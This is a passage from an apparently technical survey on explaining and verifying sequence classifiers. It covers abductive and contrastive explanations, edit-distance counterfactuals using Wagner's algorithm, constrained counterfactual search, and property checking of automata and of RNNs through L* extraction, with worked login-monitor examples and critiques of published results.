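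Fionda and colleagues run these checks with a solver for *answer set programming*, a language in which a user describes a problem by logical rules and the solver searches for solutions, called answer sets. Their program has three parts. The first lets the solver assign true or false to every proposition at every step. The second works out which subformulas are true at each step, from the smallest up to the whole formula, and discards every trace that violates the formula. The third has one switch for each observation, which forces the observation to keep its original value when the switch is on.

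The delivery agent's trace has eight switches. With all of them on, the only possible trace is the original, which violates the formula, so there is no answer set. A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is a minimal set of switches that, when on, rules out every answer set. These subsets are the AXps, and the switch for the low battery at 1 forms one by itself. A *minimal correction set* is a minimal set of switches to turn off so that an answer set exists, and these sets are the CXps. If the user turns off the switches for "low battery at 1" and "no delivery at 1", the solver finds the trace in which the agent delivers at 1 and its battery is not low.

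Existing algorithms can therefore compute the explanations. To find one AXp, a program can free the observations in a single pass, as it does with positions, calling the solver once per observation. To list all explanations, Fionda and colleagues use MARCO, which finds minimal unsatisfiable subsets and minimal correction sets together and outputs each as soon as it finds it.

*Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (2024) uses minimal unsatisfiable subsets to find the conflicting parts of formulas that no trace can satisfy. These subsets explain a fault in the formula itself, while an AXp explains the verdict on one trace.

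### Tests on real event logs

Fionda and colleagues tested the method on real traces from six event logs. Five came from the BPI Challenge 2020, a competition on analysing business processes, and the sixth records the path of sepsis patients through a hospital. For each log, a program learned a set of rules in Declare, a language of templates such as "every time A happens, B happens next", and the researchers translated the rules into an LTLf formula. They then ran the method to find all explanations of the formula's verdict on each distinct trace. After they removed 45 cases in which the formula was contradictory, 3,422 problems remained, each with a limit of 10 seconds of processor time.

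The program listed all explanations for 1,053 problems, or 31%. The medians in the table cover only these problems, and sizes are counted in observations.

| Log | Problems | Share completed | AXps per trace | CXps per trace | Size of an AXp | Size of a CXp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic declarations | 89 | 91% | 21 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| International declarations | 733 | 25% | 83 | 38 | 6 | 14 |
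| Travel permits | 1,478 | 21% | 177 | 51 | 6 | 20 |
| Prepaid travel costs | 198 | 91% | 43 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Requests for payment | 80 | 99% | 12 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Sepsis | 844 | 26% | 24 | 50 | 6 | 12 |

The researchers call the approach effective. That is fair for a user who wants one explanation, since the first AXp took 0.09 seconds on average and the first CXp about 1 second. The claim is less convincing for a user who wants the complete list, because the program finished almost all problems from the three small logs but only about a quarter or less of those from the three large ones. The unfinished problems are probably harder, as the program had typically found hundreds of AXps for them when time ran out. In 155 cases it had found no CXp because it was still listing AXps.

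The size of the explanations affects which kind a program should show first. People tend to ask for contrastive explanations, but a typical CXp here lists 12 to 20 observations, and the largest lists 144. A user would have to reverse every observation in a CXp to change the verdict. AXps are much shorter, with a median of four to six observations, so a user of these logs may find them easier to read.

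Large CXps are also a problem for Caupybara, Meng's tool for finding causes. It tries sets of observations in order of size, up to a limit set by the user. Fionda and colleagues compared Caupybara with their own program on an artificial trace that violates *N* rules of the form "if *a* happens, *b* happens next, unless the trace ends". Each rule has its own *a* and *b*. The user can repair each violation by removing *a* or adding *b*, so there are 2ᴺ CXps, each with *N* observations, but only *N* AXps, each with two.

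With a limit of 10 seconds, Caupybara could not find any CXp for *N* above 4 because there were too many sets to try. With four rules, the trace has 40 observations and about 100,000 sets of at most four. With five rules, it has 60 observations and about 6 million sets of at most five. The program by Fionda and colleagues listed all CXps up to *N* = 12, where there are 4,096 of them. A version that computes only CXps found the first one in less than 0.1 seconds but completed the list only up to *N* = 10, so listing every CXp was faster when the program also computed the AXps.

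## The smallest change that flips the label

The login monitor raises no alarm on *fsf*. The only CXp over positions is {2}, because replacing the success with a failure would set off the alarm. Deleting the success, or inserting another failure next to either existing one, would also set it off. A CXp for traces of fixed length cannot include these changes, because they change the trace's length.

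A counterfactual query finds the smallest change to a trace that would flip its label. Shvo and colleagues measure this change by *edit distance*, the least number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one trace into another. For a rejected trace, a counterfactual explanation is the sequence of edits that turns it into a nearest trace that the classifier accepts. For an accepted trace, the program runs the same search on the complement of the automaton to find a nearest rejected trace. A query fails only if the classifier gives every possible trace the same label.

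### Wagner's algorithm

In *Order n Correction for Regular Languages*, Wagner (1974) showed how to find a nearest trace in time proportional to the length of the input. He had in mind uses such as spelling correction, where the input is a faulty version of a string in the language and the nearest string is a reasonable guess at what the writer meant.

The program fills in a table with one row for each prefix of the trace and one column for each state. The entry D(*i*, *q*) is the least number of edits that turn the first *i* symbols into some trace that leads from the initial state to *q*. It is the smallest value that any of four moves gives:

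| Move | Value | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Match | D(*i* − 1, *p*) | the *i*-th symbol leads from *p* to *q* |
| Substitution | D(*i* − 1, *p*) + 1 | a different symbol leads from *p* to *q* |
| Deletion | D(*i* − 1, *q*) + 1 | none |
| Insertion | D(*i*, *p*) + 1 | some symbol leads from *p* to *q* |

For *fsf* and the login monitor, the table is:

| Prefix | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 (alarm) |
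|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *f* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *fs* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *fsf* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, reaching state 1 takes one inserted failure and reaching state 2 takes two. In the row for *fs*, the entry for state 0 is 0 because the monitor reaches it without any edits. The entry for state 2 is 1 because replacing the success with a failure gives *ff*. The answer is 1, the smallest entry for an accepting state in the last row. To recover the edits, the program traces the moves back from this entry. It can delete the *s*, replace it with *f*, or insert an *f* next to either failure.

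The same table also gives the smallest change that removes an alarm, because complementing a DFA only changes which columns count as accepting. For *fff*, which already raises the alarm, the last row is 2, 1, 0. The nearest trace without an alarm ends in state 1 and takes one edit, which replaces the middle failure with a success or a reset.

Insertions need some care, because they refer to entries in the same row. One solution is to work out in advance, for every pair of states and every symbol, the cheapest way to turn that symbol into a string that leads from one state to the other. Allauzen and Mohri (2009), in *Linear-Space Computation of the Edit-Distance between a String and a Finite Automaton*, give the running time of Wagner's algorithm as proportional to

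*n* × *m*²

for a trace of *n* symbols and an automaton with *m* states. For the login monitor and 100 events, this is 900 steps, up to a constant factor.

Allauzen and Mohri treat the problem as finding a shortest path. Each table entry is a point, each move is a link between two points, and the length of a link is the weight of the edit. A standard shortest-path method then takes time proportional to *n* × (states + transitions) × log *m*, which is an improvement for large automata in which most pairs of states have no transition between them. For the packet-inspection automaton and an input of 156 symbols, it lowers the bound from about 146 billion steps to about 6.5 billion. The program also needs little memory, because each row of the table depends only on itself and the row before. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) describes the same computation as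 an intersection of two weighted automata. These automata add the weights along a run and take the minimum over all runs, whereas the computation for Shapley values multiplies and adds.

Searching for an accepted trace also works on nondeterministic automata, because it only has to find one accepting run. Searching for a rejected trace requires a DFA, which Cuartas Granada and colleagues could not obtain for the packet-inspection automaton. A user of their software could therefore ask for the smallest change that makes a packet match one of the patterns, but not for the smallest change that stops a match.

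The same contrast holds for regular expressions. Allauzen and Mohri credit Myers and Miller with an algorithm that finds the distance from a trace to an expression in time proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the automaton built from the expression. Finding the nearest string that the expression does *not* match is PSPACE-hard, for the same reason that finding an AXp can be.

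### DISC's sentences

DISC turns the edits into English sentences. Each begins "The binary classifier would have accepted the trace" and ends with "had X been observed instead of Y" for a substitution, "had X been observed following the observation of Y" for an insertion, or "had X been removed from the trace" for a deletion. Shvo and colleagues give examples for automata learned from four of their datasets.

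| Dataset | What the automaton recognises | Last event shown in the rejected trace | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatteryLow | malware family DroidKungFu4 | `read` | remove `read` |
| BootCompleted | malware family DroidDream | `writev` | `getuid32` instead of `writev` |
| Crystal Island | the goal of talking to Ford, a character in the game | "move hall" | add "move sittingarea" after "move hall" |
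| StarCraft | the scripted player EconomyMilitaryRush | "attack move move" | "harvest move" instead of "attack move move" |

In the first example, the trace consists of six system calls: `sendto`, `epoll_wait`, `recvfrom`, `gettid`, `getpid` and `read`. The automaton is in its accepting state after the fifth call and leaves it on the sixth. The user can therefore see from the sentence that the final call, `read`, changed the label from "yes" to "no".

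The templates are less clear when a symbol occurs more than once. On *sfsf*, deleting the second success gives *sff* and raises the alarm. The sentence would be "had *s* been removed from the trace", but a user who removes the first success gets *fsf*, which raises no alarm. DISC defines all three edits to act on the first occurrence of a symbol, so they cannot express the deletion that raises the alarm. They also cannot insert a symbol at the start of a trace, because an inserted symbol has to follow an existing one. Shvo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not consider repeated symbols and say this is easy to handle. Adding the position would be enough, as in "had the third event been removed". The problem arises in their own data, where the trace in the DroidDream example contains `clock_gettime` three times in its first four calls.

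An accurate sentence still concerns only one automaton, and DISC's Bayesian step can leave the final label unchanged.

### Several nearest traces

DISC returns one nearest trace, although there are often several. For *fsf* there are four: *ff*, *fff*, *ffsf* and *fsff*. A user who sees only *ff* may conclude that the success prevented the alarm, while one who sees only *fsff* may conclude that there were too few failures.

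Shvo and colleagues also give an example from their office building. An agent goes from office A through hallways H2 and H1 to a restroom, and the automaton for the coffee machine K rejects the trace. The published counterfactual replaces the restroom with K. According to the automaton's transition table, five other single edits would also have led to acceptance:

- inserting K before A, after A or after H1
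- replacing A or H2 with K

In all five new traces the agent still ends up in the restroom. They count as accepted because the accepting state is absorbing.

Absorbing states can make the distance uninformative. The StarCraft automaton accepts every trace that starts with "harvest produce", so inserting this event at the beginning of any rejected trace flips its label. Every rejected trace is therefore one edit away from acceptance, however closely it resembles the player's usual behaviour.

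*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) relates the problem to the account of counterfactuals by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds. A full counterfactual explanation would then be a list of alternatives, joined by "or", that covers every nearest input with a different label. The paper studies classifiers with a fixed number of features and measures distance by the number of features changed. It points out that a full explanation would require finding all the smallest CXps and every way of changing the label with each of them, which takes a lot of computation and may be infeasible if a feature has infinitely many values.

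With an automaton, a program can get all the nearest traces from Wagner's table by recording every move that reaches an entry with the fewest edits, instead of just one. These moves form a nondeterministic automaton that accepts exactly the nearest traces and needs at most one state per table entry. Listing the traces may still be impractical. A trace of 30 successes has 90 nearest traces with an alarm, each containing one pair of failures. For 21 failures in a row, the nearest traces without an alarm replace each of the ten failures in even positions with a success or a reset. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 nearest traces, but the table has only 22 × 3 = 66 entries. A user would learn more from the summary "if events 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 had not been failures" than from any of the 1,024 traces.

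Ignatiev and colleagues propose a shorter kind of answer, a *conjunctive counterfactual explanation*. It gives new values to some features and keeps the old values of others, so that the label changes whatever values the remaining features take. For *fsf* with its length fixed, one such explanation is "if the second event had been a failure and the first had stayed a failure", because the alarm then goes off whatever the third event is. This explanation covers three traces and shows the user which part of the original trace the change depends on.

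### What an edit costs

Counting edits gives every edit the same weight. In the office, replacing the restroom with the coffee machine counts the same as replacing one hallway with the next, however far apart they are. In a login log, deleting a success counts the same as replacing it with a failure, although the first means that someone never logged in and the second means that someone mistyped a password.

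Allauzen and Mohri's algorithm works unchanged with any non-negative cost for each edit, but the costs determine which traces are nearest. If a substitution costs 2 and the other edits cost 1, *fff* is no longer a nearest trace to *fsf*. If deletions cost half as much as insertions and substitutions, *ff* is the only nearest trace. An engineer who suspects that the server sometimes fails to record events could give insertions a low cost. The query then amounts to asking which missing events would have changed the verdict. Shvo and colleagues give every edit a cost of 1 and do not test other costs.

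### Ruling out impossible edits

Edit weights cannot rule out impossible traces. Suppose the server locks an account after two failures in a row and records no login attempts until someone resets the password. Two of the four nearest traces to *fsf* are then impossible, because *fff* and *ffsf* both contain a login attempt on a locked account.

To exclude such traces, an engineer can describe the possible ones with a second automaton. Here it needs four states:

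- unlocked, and the last event was not a failure
- unlocked, and the last event was a failure
- locked
- a rejecting absorbing state for login attempts on a locked account

The program runs Wagner's algorithm on the product of this automaton and the login monitor. The product has at most 12 states. Only *ff* and *fsff* remain.

The restriction can also increase the distance. One edit is enough to raise the alarm on *fsfss*, but every such edit leaves another login attempt right after two failures in a row. The nearest possible traces are two edits away. One of them is *fsffr*, where a password reset follows the two failures in a row.

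In the office example, an automaton that accepts only traces of the form "a starting place, then hallways, then one goal" excludes five of the six nearest traces. The one left is the published trace, in which the agent goes to the coffee machine instead of the restroom.

Shvo and colleagues use the same product construction to modify a classifier, but here the product only limits the search and leaves the classifier unchanged. For the reverse query, the program has to complement the classifier before forming the product with the automaton of possible traces. If it complemented the product instead, the search would include all the impossible traces.

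A strict limit is not always appropriate, since an unusual trace may still be possible. Allauzen and Mohri define the distance to a weighted automaton, which assigns a weight to each trace. The program then minimises the new trace's weight plus its edit distance from the original. If rare traces have high weights, the program proposes one only when the alternatives need many more edits.

### A different label for the same fact

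A plausible edit may change the label without changing the fact that the label stands for. If the DroidKungFu4 trace had not contained `read`, the automaton would have accepted it, but the program would still have had the same author. The counterfactual is true of the classifier but gives no information about where the malware came from. A rejected system-call trace isn't a faulty attempt at a trace from another family, so the nearest accepted trace isn't a guess at what was intended, as the nearest word is in spelling correction.

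The Crystal Island example has a similar problem. The automaton can predict that a player who enters the sitting area has the goal of talking to Ford, even if the player never talks to him. Adding the move into the sitting area to the trace changes the evidence about the player's goal, but not the goal itself.

This matters most when people treat a counterfactual as advice. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of methods for numeric time series, give the example of suggesting lifestyle changes to prevent an unfavourable event. They write that such a change must be plausible and feasible for the person concerned, as well as flip the model's output. It must also affect the outcome itself, which no search over the classifier can establish. The reverse query is useful to someone who cares only about the label, such as the author of a malicious program looking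 for the smallest change in system calls that escapes detection.

### Temporal constraints with a black-box predictor

Companies often use a model that is not an automaton to predict how a case will end, such as whether a customer will accept a loan offer. The company's rules about the order of events may still be simple enough for an automaton to express. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches for a change to a trace that flips the prediction, and guarantees that the changes it makes during the search respect these rules. The rules are written in a version of LTLf with exactly one activity at each step.

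Their example is an estate agency that predicts whether a negotiation over a flat will succeed. The model predicts failure for this trace:

apply, automatic check, manual check, phone, OK, offer, phone, book an appointment

The agency has two rules. First, it must run the automatic check, and any manual check must come later. The formula for this rule is "(not manual check) until automatic check". Second, it must contact a customer by only one of phone, text message and email. Replacing the last activity with "send documents" changes the prediction and obeys both rules. Another candidate also swaps the two checks, which violates the first rule.

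The search uses a *genetic algorithm*, which keeps a population of candidate traces and improves it for up to 100 generations. In each generation, the best-scoring half survives. The program then combines pairs of candidates (*crossover*) and makes random changes to the results (*mutation*). The score depends on whether the prediction flips, how much the trace has changed and how far it is from the nearest training trace.

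Ordinary crossover and mutation can break the rules, so Buliga and colleagues restrict both. In crossover, the new trace keeps every activity of the original that the rules mention, which in the example means the two checks and the two phone calls. The other positions may take activities from the parents, but only ones the rules do not mention. The new trace still obeys the rules because swapping one unmentioned activity for another cannot change whether a trace satisfies them.

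For mutation there are two strategies. The first, *aPriori*, also replaces only unmentioned activities with unmentioned ones. The second, *Online*, uses the DFA for the rules. To change the activity at position *i*, the program does the following:

1. It runs the DFA on the activities before position *i* to find the current state.
2. It finds the state to which the present activity leads.
3. It picks a replacement at random from the activities that lead to the same state and that occur at position *i* in some past trace.

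The DFA passes through the same states as before, so it still accepts. Online allows more changes than aPriori. Once the automatic check has taken place, the first rule holds whatever happens next, so this rule allows any activity to replace the phone call in fourth position. aPriori would still exclude the two checks as replacements.

The proofs assume that the original trace obeys the rules, and guarantee only that the new traces obey them too. Both strategies rule out some permissible changes. The agency could have replaced both phone calls with emails without breaking a rule. But an email in fourth position takes the DFA to a different state from a phone call, so Online does not allow it, and aPriori never changes a phone call. Neither strategy can move the automatic check to another position. Both keep the length of the trace, so they cannot add or remove an event. A search with Wagner's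 algorithm on a product automaton has none of these restrictions, but requires a classifier that is itself an automaton.

### Results on three datasets

Buliga and colleagues tested the method on one synthetic dataset about insurance-style claims (4,800 traces, 16 different activities) and two real ones about loan applications, BPIC2012 (4,685 traces, 36 activities) and BPIC2017 (31,413 traces, 26 activities). The predictor was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. For each setting, they took 15 test traces and asked for 5 to 20 counterfactuals per trace. They also varied whether the rules involved 10%, 25% or 50% of the activities.

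They compared their strategies with an ordinary genetic algorithm and with a "mutate and retry" method that repeats each mutation until the trace obeys the rules. The table gives the average share of activities that the counterfactuals changed.

| Dataset | Activities in the rules | Ordinary | Mutate and retry | aPriori | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10% | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
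| Claims | 50% | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| BPIC2012 | 10% | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| BPIC2012 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| BPIC2017 | 10% | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BPIC2017 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because two of those numbers conflict. On BPIC2017, the paper reports that the ordinary algorithm changed 60% of the activities in traces of at least 20 steps, which is at least 12 changes, but its separate count of changes averages about 7.

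Constraints only remove candidates, so they can never bring the nearest counterfactual closer. On BPIC2017 with the larger set of rules, the ordinary algorithm's counterfactuals changed more than six times as many activities as aPriori's, even though it could have returned the same traces. Its results were therefore far from the smallest possible changes. The restricted strategies did better partly because they could change fewer positions. For the same reason, their counterfactuals resembled each other more, so the user had fewer real alternatives.

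The ordinary algorithm's suggestions followed the rules 80% to 99% of the time on average, so in the worst setting about one in five was impossible or forbidden. Its score included a term for following the rules, but the formula as printed adds this term to a sum of penalties, which would penalize traces for following the rules. This does not affect aPriori or Online, whose new traces always follow them.

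The search was slow on the loan data. When the rules mentioned half the activities, aPriori took 451 seconds per trace on BPIC2012 and 261 on BPIC2017, Online took 780 and 463, and mutating and retrying took 1,500 and 566. On the claims data, all four methods finished within ten seconds. For comparison, Wagner's bound for a trace of 35 events and an automaton with ten states is 3,500 steps, which a modern computer runs in a tiny fraction of a second.

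### What a user loses without an automaton

The program runs the predictor on each candidate, so a user can trust that a reported counterfactual flips the prediction. But the genetic algorithm cannot show that no smaller change exists. If it finds nothing, the user cannot tell whether no counterfactual exists or the search stopped too early. The algorithm also cannot return all the nearest traces, and because it makes random choices, two runs may give different answers to the same question. Wagner's algorithm avoids all these problems.

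Earlier methods for predicting business processes have even weaker guarantees. Buliga and colleagues describe one from 2023, CREATED, which also uses a genetic algorithm but scores candidates by their probability under a Markov chain. Improbable traces score poorly, but no rule is guaranteed to hold.

Some of the lost guarantees can be recovered if the predictor is not a complete black box. Ignatiev and colleagues compute conjunctive counterfactual explanations for XGBoost models and ReLU neural networks, using solvers that analyze the model itself. They report that the method is efficient in practice, and that its explanations guarantee the new prediction for a whole set of inputs while generally changing no more features than those of popular search methods. Their experiments do not cover temporal rules. For traces of a fixed length, an engineer could in principle encode such rules as constraints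 on a DFA's state at each step, much as DISC's learner encodes its training traces.

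## Checking properties of an automaton, and of a neural network through one

A counterfactual query concerns one trace, but a user may also need to know whether a classifier obeys a rule on every possible trace. For example, a security team might require that the login monitor never raise the alarm before two logins have failed. If the classifier is an automaton, a program can use *model checking* to either prove that it obeys the rule or find a trace that breaks it. If the classifier is a neural network, the program can learn an automaton from it and check that instead, but the result may not hold for the network.

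### From a property to a witness

Suppose a user expects that no trace with an alarm ends in a password reset. The check has four steps:

1. The user writes the property as a formula. "Always eventually not *r*" is enough, because over finite traces it means that the last event is not *r*.
2. The program negates the formula and builds an automaton for the traces that violate the property, which here are the traces that end in a reset. This automaton has two states, "last event was a reset", which accepts, and "last event was not a reset".
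3. The program forms the product of this automaton and the login monitor, which has six pairs of states.
4. It searches the product breadth-first for a pair in which both halves accept.

| Events read | New pairs reached | Shortest trace to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, not a reset) | the empty trace |
| 1 | (1, not a reset), (0, reset) | *f*, *r* |
| 2 | (2, not a reset) | *ff* |
| 3 | (2, reset) | *ffr* |

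Both states in the last pair are accepting, so the property is false and *ffr* is a shortest witness. It shows that a reset does not cancel an alarm. The user still has to decide whether the monitor is faulty or the expectation was mistaken.

The security team's rule is that every trace with an alarm contains at least two failures. This rule passes the same check, as the earlier search with a failure counter showed.

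This rule states a *necessary* condition for an alarm. A monitor that never raises the alarm would also pass, because it accepts no traces that could break the rule. The team should therefore also check a *sufficient* condition, such as "every trace with two failures in a row raises the alarm". The program does this by searching for a trace that meets the condition but that the monitor rejects. The same kind of search can compare a classifier before and after an edit.

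### The cost of translating a formula

For a classifier with *m* states and a property automaton with *k* states, the search takes time proportional to |Σ| × *m* × *k*. In the example that is 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 steps, up to a constant factor. If the property is an LTLf formula, *k* can be very large.

A program can translate a formula with *n* parts into a nondeterministic automaton with roughly 2ⁿ states, because each state records which parts of the formula still have to come true. Converting this automaton to a DFA can produce up to about 2^(2ⁿ) states.

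Some rules do need that many. Suppose a log consists of sessions of *n* events, each a failure or a success, with a marker before each session, and the rule is "the last session repeats an earlier one exactly". A formula for this rule has a length proportional to *n*², since it compares the sessions event by event. A DFA's state has to record which of the 2ⁿ possible sessions have already occurred. With *n* = 5, there are 32 possible sessions and 2³² (over four billion) sets of them, and each set needs its own state. A nondeterministic automaton needs fewer than 200 states, because a run can pick the session that will be repeated and record only that one.

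A property check can avoid the second exponential because the program only has to find one trace that violates the property, and a search for an accepted trace also works on a nondeterministic automaton. To do this, the program has to negate the formula before translating it. Otherwise it would have to complement a nondeterministic automaton, which generally means converting it to a DFA.

### Properties of DISC's automata

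Shvo and colleagues state properties of several automata that DISC learned. For example, the automaton for the Crystal Island goal of talking to Ford accepts only traces that contain "talk ford" or "move sittingarea". A user can check this by deleting all transitions on these two events and testing whether an accepting state is still reachable. The product construction does the same thing, because the automaton for violations allows only events other than these two.

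The StarCraft automaton for the player EconomyMilitaryRush accepts only traces that contain "move produce" or "harvest produce". Containing one of these is not sufficient, since "move produce" occurs four times in a rejected trace that Shvo and colleagues give as an example. The automaton accepts every trace that starts with "harvest produce".

For the office classifier that recognises the coffee machine K as the goal, the 2020 preprint claims the property "always eventually do K". The appendix defines satisfaction to mean that every trace the automaton accepts satisfies the formula. By this definition the claim is false. The accepting state is absorbing, so the automaton accepts the trace K, A, in which the agent gets coffee and then goes to office A. Over finite traces, "always eventually K" requires the last event to be K, so this trace violates the property.

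The claim also fails over infinite traces, where the formula requires infinitely many visits to the coffee machine. An agent could visit it once and then stay in office A forever. The automaton would reach its accepting state at the first event and never leave it, so any reasonable definition of acceptance would count this trace as accepted.

"Eventually K" does hold, because only the event K leads into the accepting state. This is consistent with another example in the preprint, which describes the accepted traces as ending with coffee "followed by anything". "Always eventually K" holds if the user considers only the traces that can occur in the office, which end as soon as the agent reaches its goal.

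Restricting the traces can change the answer to other checks too. Suppose a user wants to verify that the automaton never accepts a trace in which an agent visits a restroom before the coffee machine. The check fails with the witness H2, restroom, H1, K, because after H2 the automaton is in state 3, where it ignores restrooms. In the office no agent produces this trace, because each agent stops at its first goal. If the program adds the automaton for possible traces to the product, the property holds. The proof then depends on an assumption about the agents, which may be wrong.

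### Learning an automaton by asking questions

A recurrent neural network has no table of states to search, only a vector of numbers that can take a huge or infinite number of values. Many methods for extracting an automaton from such a network build on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton for an unknown regular language using two kinds of query:

- A *membership query* asks whether one given trace belongs to the language.
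- An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed DFA is correct. If it is not, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a trace that the DFA classifies wrongly.

To learn the login monitor, L* can start with membership queries for the empty trace, *f*, *s* and *r*. None of these raises the alarm, so the first hypothesis is a one-state DFA that rejects everything. An equivalence query returns the counterexample *ff*, and L* adds *ff* and its prefix *f* to its table. The table doesn't yet distinguish *f* from the empty trace, since neither raises the alarm. One more failure raises it only after *f*, so L* adds a column for "one more failure".

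| Trace | Does it raise the alarm? | Does it raise the alarm with one more *f*? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | no | no |
| *f* | no | yes |
| *ff* | yes | yes |

Each distinct row becomes a state. To find the transitions, L* extends each trace by one symbol and looks for a matching row. For example, *fs* has the same row as the empty trace, so a success leads from the second state back to the first. The result is the three-state login monitor, which passes the next equivalence query. In total, L* makes 17 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

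If all the answers are correct and the language is regular, L* finds the smallest DFA. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

A program can answer a membership query about a neural network by running the network on the trace. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many traces to compare and the network's language may not be regular. Even for traces of one fixed length, Marzouk and colleagues' hardness result for recurrent ReLU networks rules out a fast exact test unless P = NP. In practice, programs compare the network and the hypothesis on a random sample of traces.

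### Checking the property while learning

The simplest approach is to extract an automaton first and then check the property on it. This can go wrong in two ways. The automaton may obey the property while the network does not, or the check may return a witness that the network in fact classifies correctly. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, combine the two stages in a loop:

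1. L* proposes a hypothesis based on membership queries to the network.
2. The program checks whether the hypothesis obeys the property.
3. If the check returns a witness, the program runs the network on it. If the network also accepts the trace, the program reports a real violation and stops. Otherwise the hypothesis was wrong about this trace, and L* uses it as a counterexample.
4. If the hypothesis obeys the property, the program draws random traces and looks for one that the network accepts but the hypothesis rejects. If it finds one, L* uses it as a counterexample. If it finds none, the program reports that the property is satisfied.

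Suppose a network is trained to imitate the login monitor, and the property to check is that no trace with an alarm ends in a reset. The first hypothesis rejects everything, so it obeys the property. Random sampling then finds a trace such as *ff*, and the next hypothesis is the login monitor. The check returns *ffr*, and the program runs the network on it. An alarm would confirm the violation. If there is no alarm, the network treats resets differently from the monitor, and L* has to refine the hypothesis.

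Every violation the program reports is genuine, however poor the hypothesis, because the program has run the network on the trace. A report that the property is satisfied depends on the random sample.

Step 4 looks only for traces that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. The hypothesis may accept traces that the network rejects, because if all the traces it accepts obey the property, so does the subset that the network accepts. The hypothesis therefore only has to be as precise as the property requires.

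The property can describe only part of the task. Khmelnitsky and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises valid XML documents. No finite automaton can do this, since tags can be nested to any depth. But an automaton can express the weaker rule that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it, which the program can check. To check that the network accepts every trace it should accept, the program reverses the network's outputs and complements the automaton for those traces.

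Khmelnitsky and colleagues describe another method, by Mayr and colleagues, that directly learns an automaton for a recurrent network's violations of a property. It answers each membership query with "yes" only if the network accepts the trace and the trace breaks the property. The method needs only a test of whether a trace obeys the property, so the property does not have to be regular. Other methods convert the recurrent network into a feed-forward one and analyse its weights. One of them gives a complete answer, but only for properties that depend on a limited number of steps.

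### Comparison with sampling and with extracting first

To compare the methods, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states and five symbols, and trained an LSTM network on traces from each. They kept only networks with more than 95% accuracy on the training set. They made 138 properties by turning some rejecting states of the original DFAs into accepting ones. Every original DFA obeys its properties, so any violation is an error in what its network learned. Each run was limited to ten minutes.

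| Method | Average time | Properties found violated | Average length of a witness | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check while learning | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Checking a property while learning the automaton took about 130 times fewer queries than extracting the automaton first and then checking it, and the final automata averaged 26 states instead of 319. The witnesses were also ten times shorter than those found by random sampling, so they would be easier for a user to read.

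However, random sampling found more violations. Checking while learning missed a violation in at least 13 cases. If the average time of 21 seconds includes runs that reached the time limit, at most four of the 138 runs reached it, so in at least nine of these cases the program wrongly reported that the property was satisfied.

The difference in speed is also partly due to the test setup. The random sampler had to test about 16.6 million traces before it could report success. At its average speed, that would have taken about an hour and a half, so it would normally have reached the time limit if it found no violation. The other two methods used a different formula, which required only about 16,600 traces for the first equivalence query. That number would have been enough for the random sampler too, although it might then have found fewer violations.

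Another test used seven networks trained on records of who met whom, and when, in places such as schools, offices and a hospital. The networks had to recognise chains of contacts along which an infection could have spread, so the meetings had to be in the right order. The property checked was that each person in an accepted chain had met the next one at some time. The networks averaged 99% accuracy on test data, but all three methods found a violation in every network.

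Checking while learning took 0.41 seconds on average and always found a chain of two people who had never met. Extracting first also found chains of two, but took 656 seconds. Random sampling took 0.48 seconds. Its witnesses averaged 13 people, mainly because one had 71; the other six had between two and seven. The networks had trained only on chains of 5 to 15 people, so their high test accuracy did not measure how well they classified chains of two.

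### Turning one error into a family

The hypothesis can also reveal errors related to the witness. If the witness passes through a state that lies on a loop, the program can add repetitions of the loop and test the longer traces on the network. In the login monitor, for example, a success leads from state 2 back to state 2, so the program can extend the witness *ffr* to *ffsr*, *ffssr* and so on. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call such a family of traces a "faulty flow".

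In one case, the witness was *abcee*, and *abce* formed a loop in the hypothesis. The researchers built 100 traces by repeating *abce* from 1 to 100 times before the final *e*, and the network wrongly accepted all of them.

They automated this test by trying the loops at each point of a witness. For each loop, the program tests from 1 to 100 repetitions and reports a faulty flow if more than 20 of the resulting traces are violations. It found a faulty flow for 81 of the 109 witnesses. This tells a user that the network mishandles a pattern, not just an isolated trace. But because the threshold is only 20, the network may still classify many of the traces in a reported flow correctly.

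### What the statistical guarantee covers

The guarantee has two parameters. The *error* ε is the largest acceptable probability that a random trace is a violation, meaning that the network accepts it even though it breaks the property. The *failure probability* γ is the accepted risk that the sample is misleading. If the program reports that the property holds, then with probability at least 1 − γ, the chance that a random trace is a violation is below ε.

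The number of traces needed comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*. Let *p* be the true probability of a violation, and suppose a sample of *n* traces contains *k* violations. Then

P(|*p* − *k*/*n*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²)

Setting the right side equal to γ and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²)

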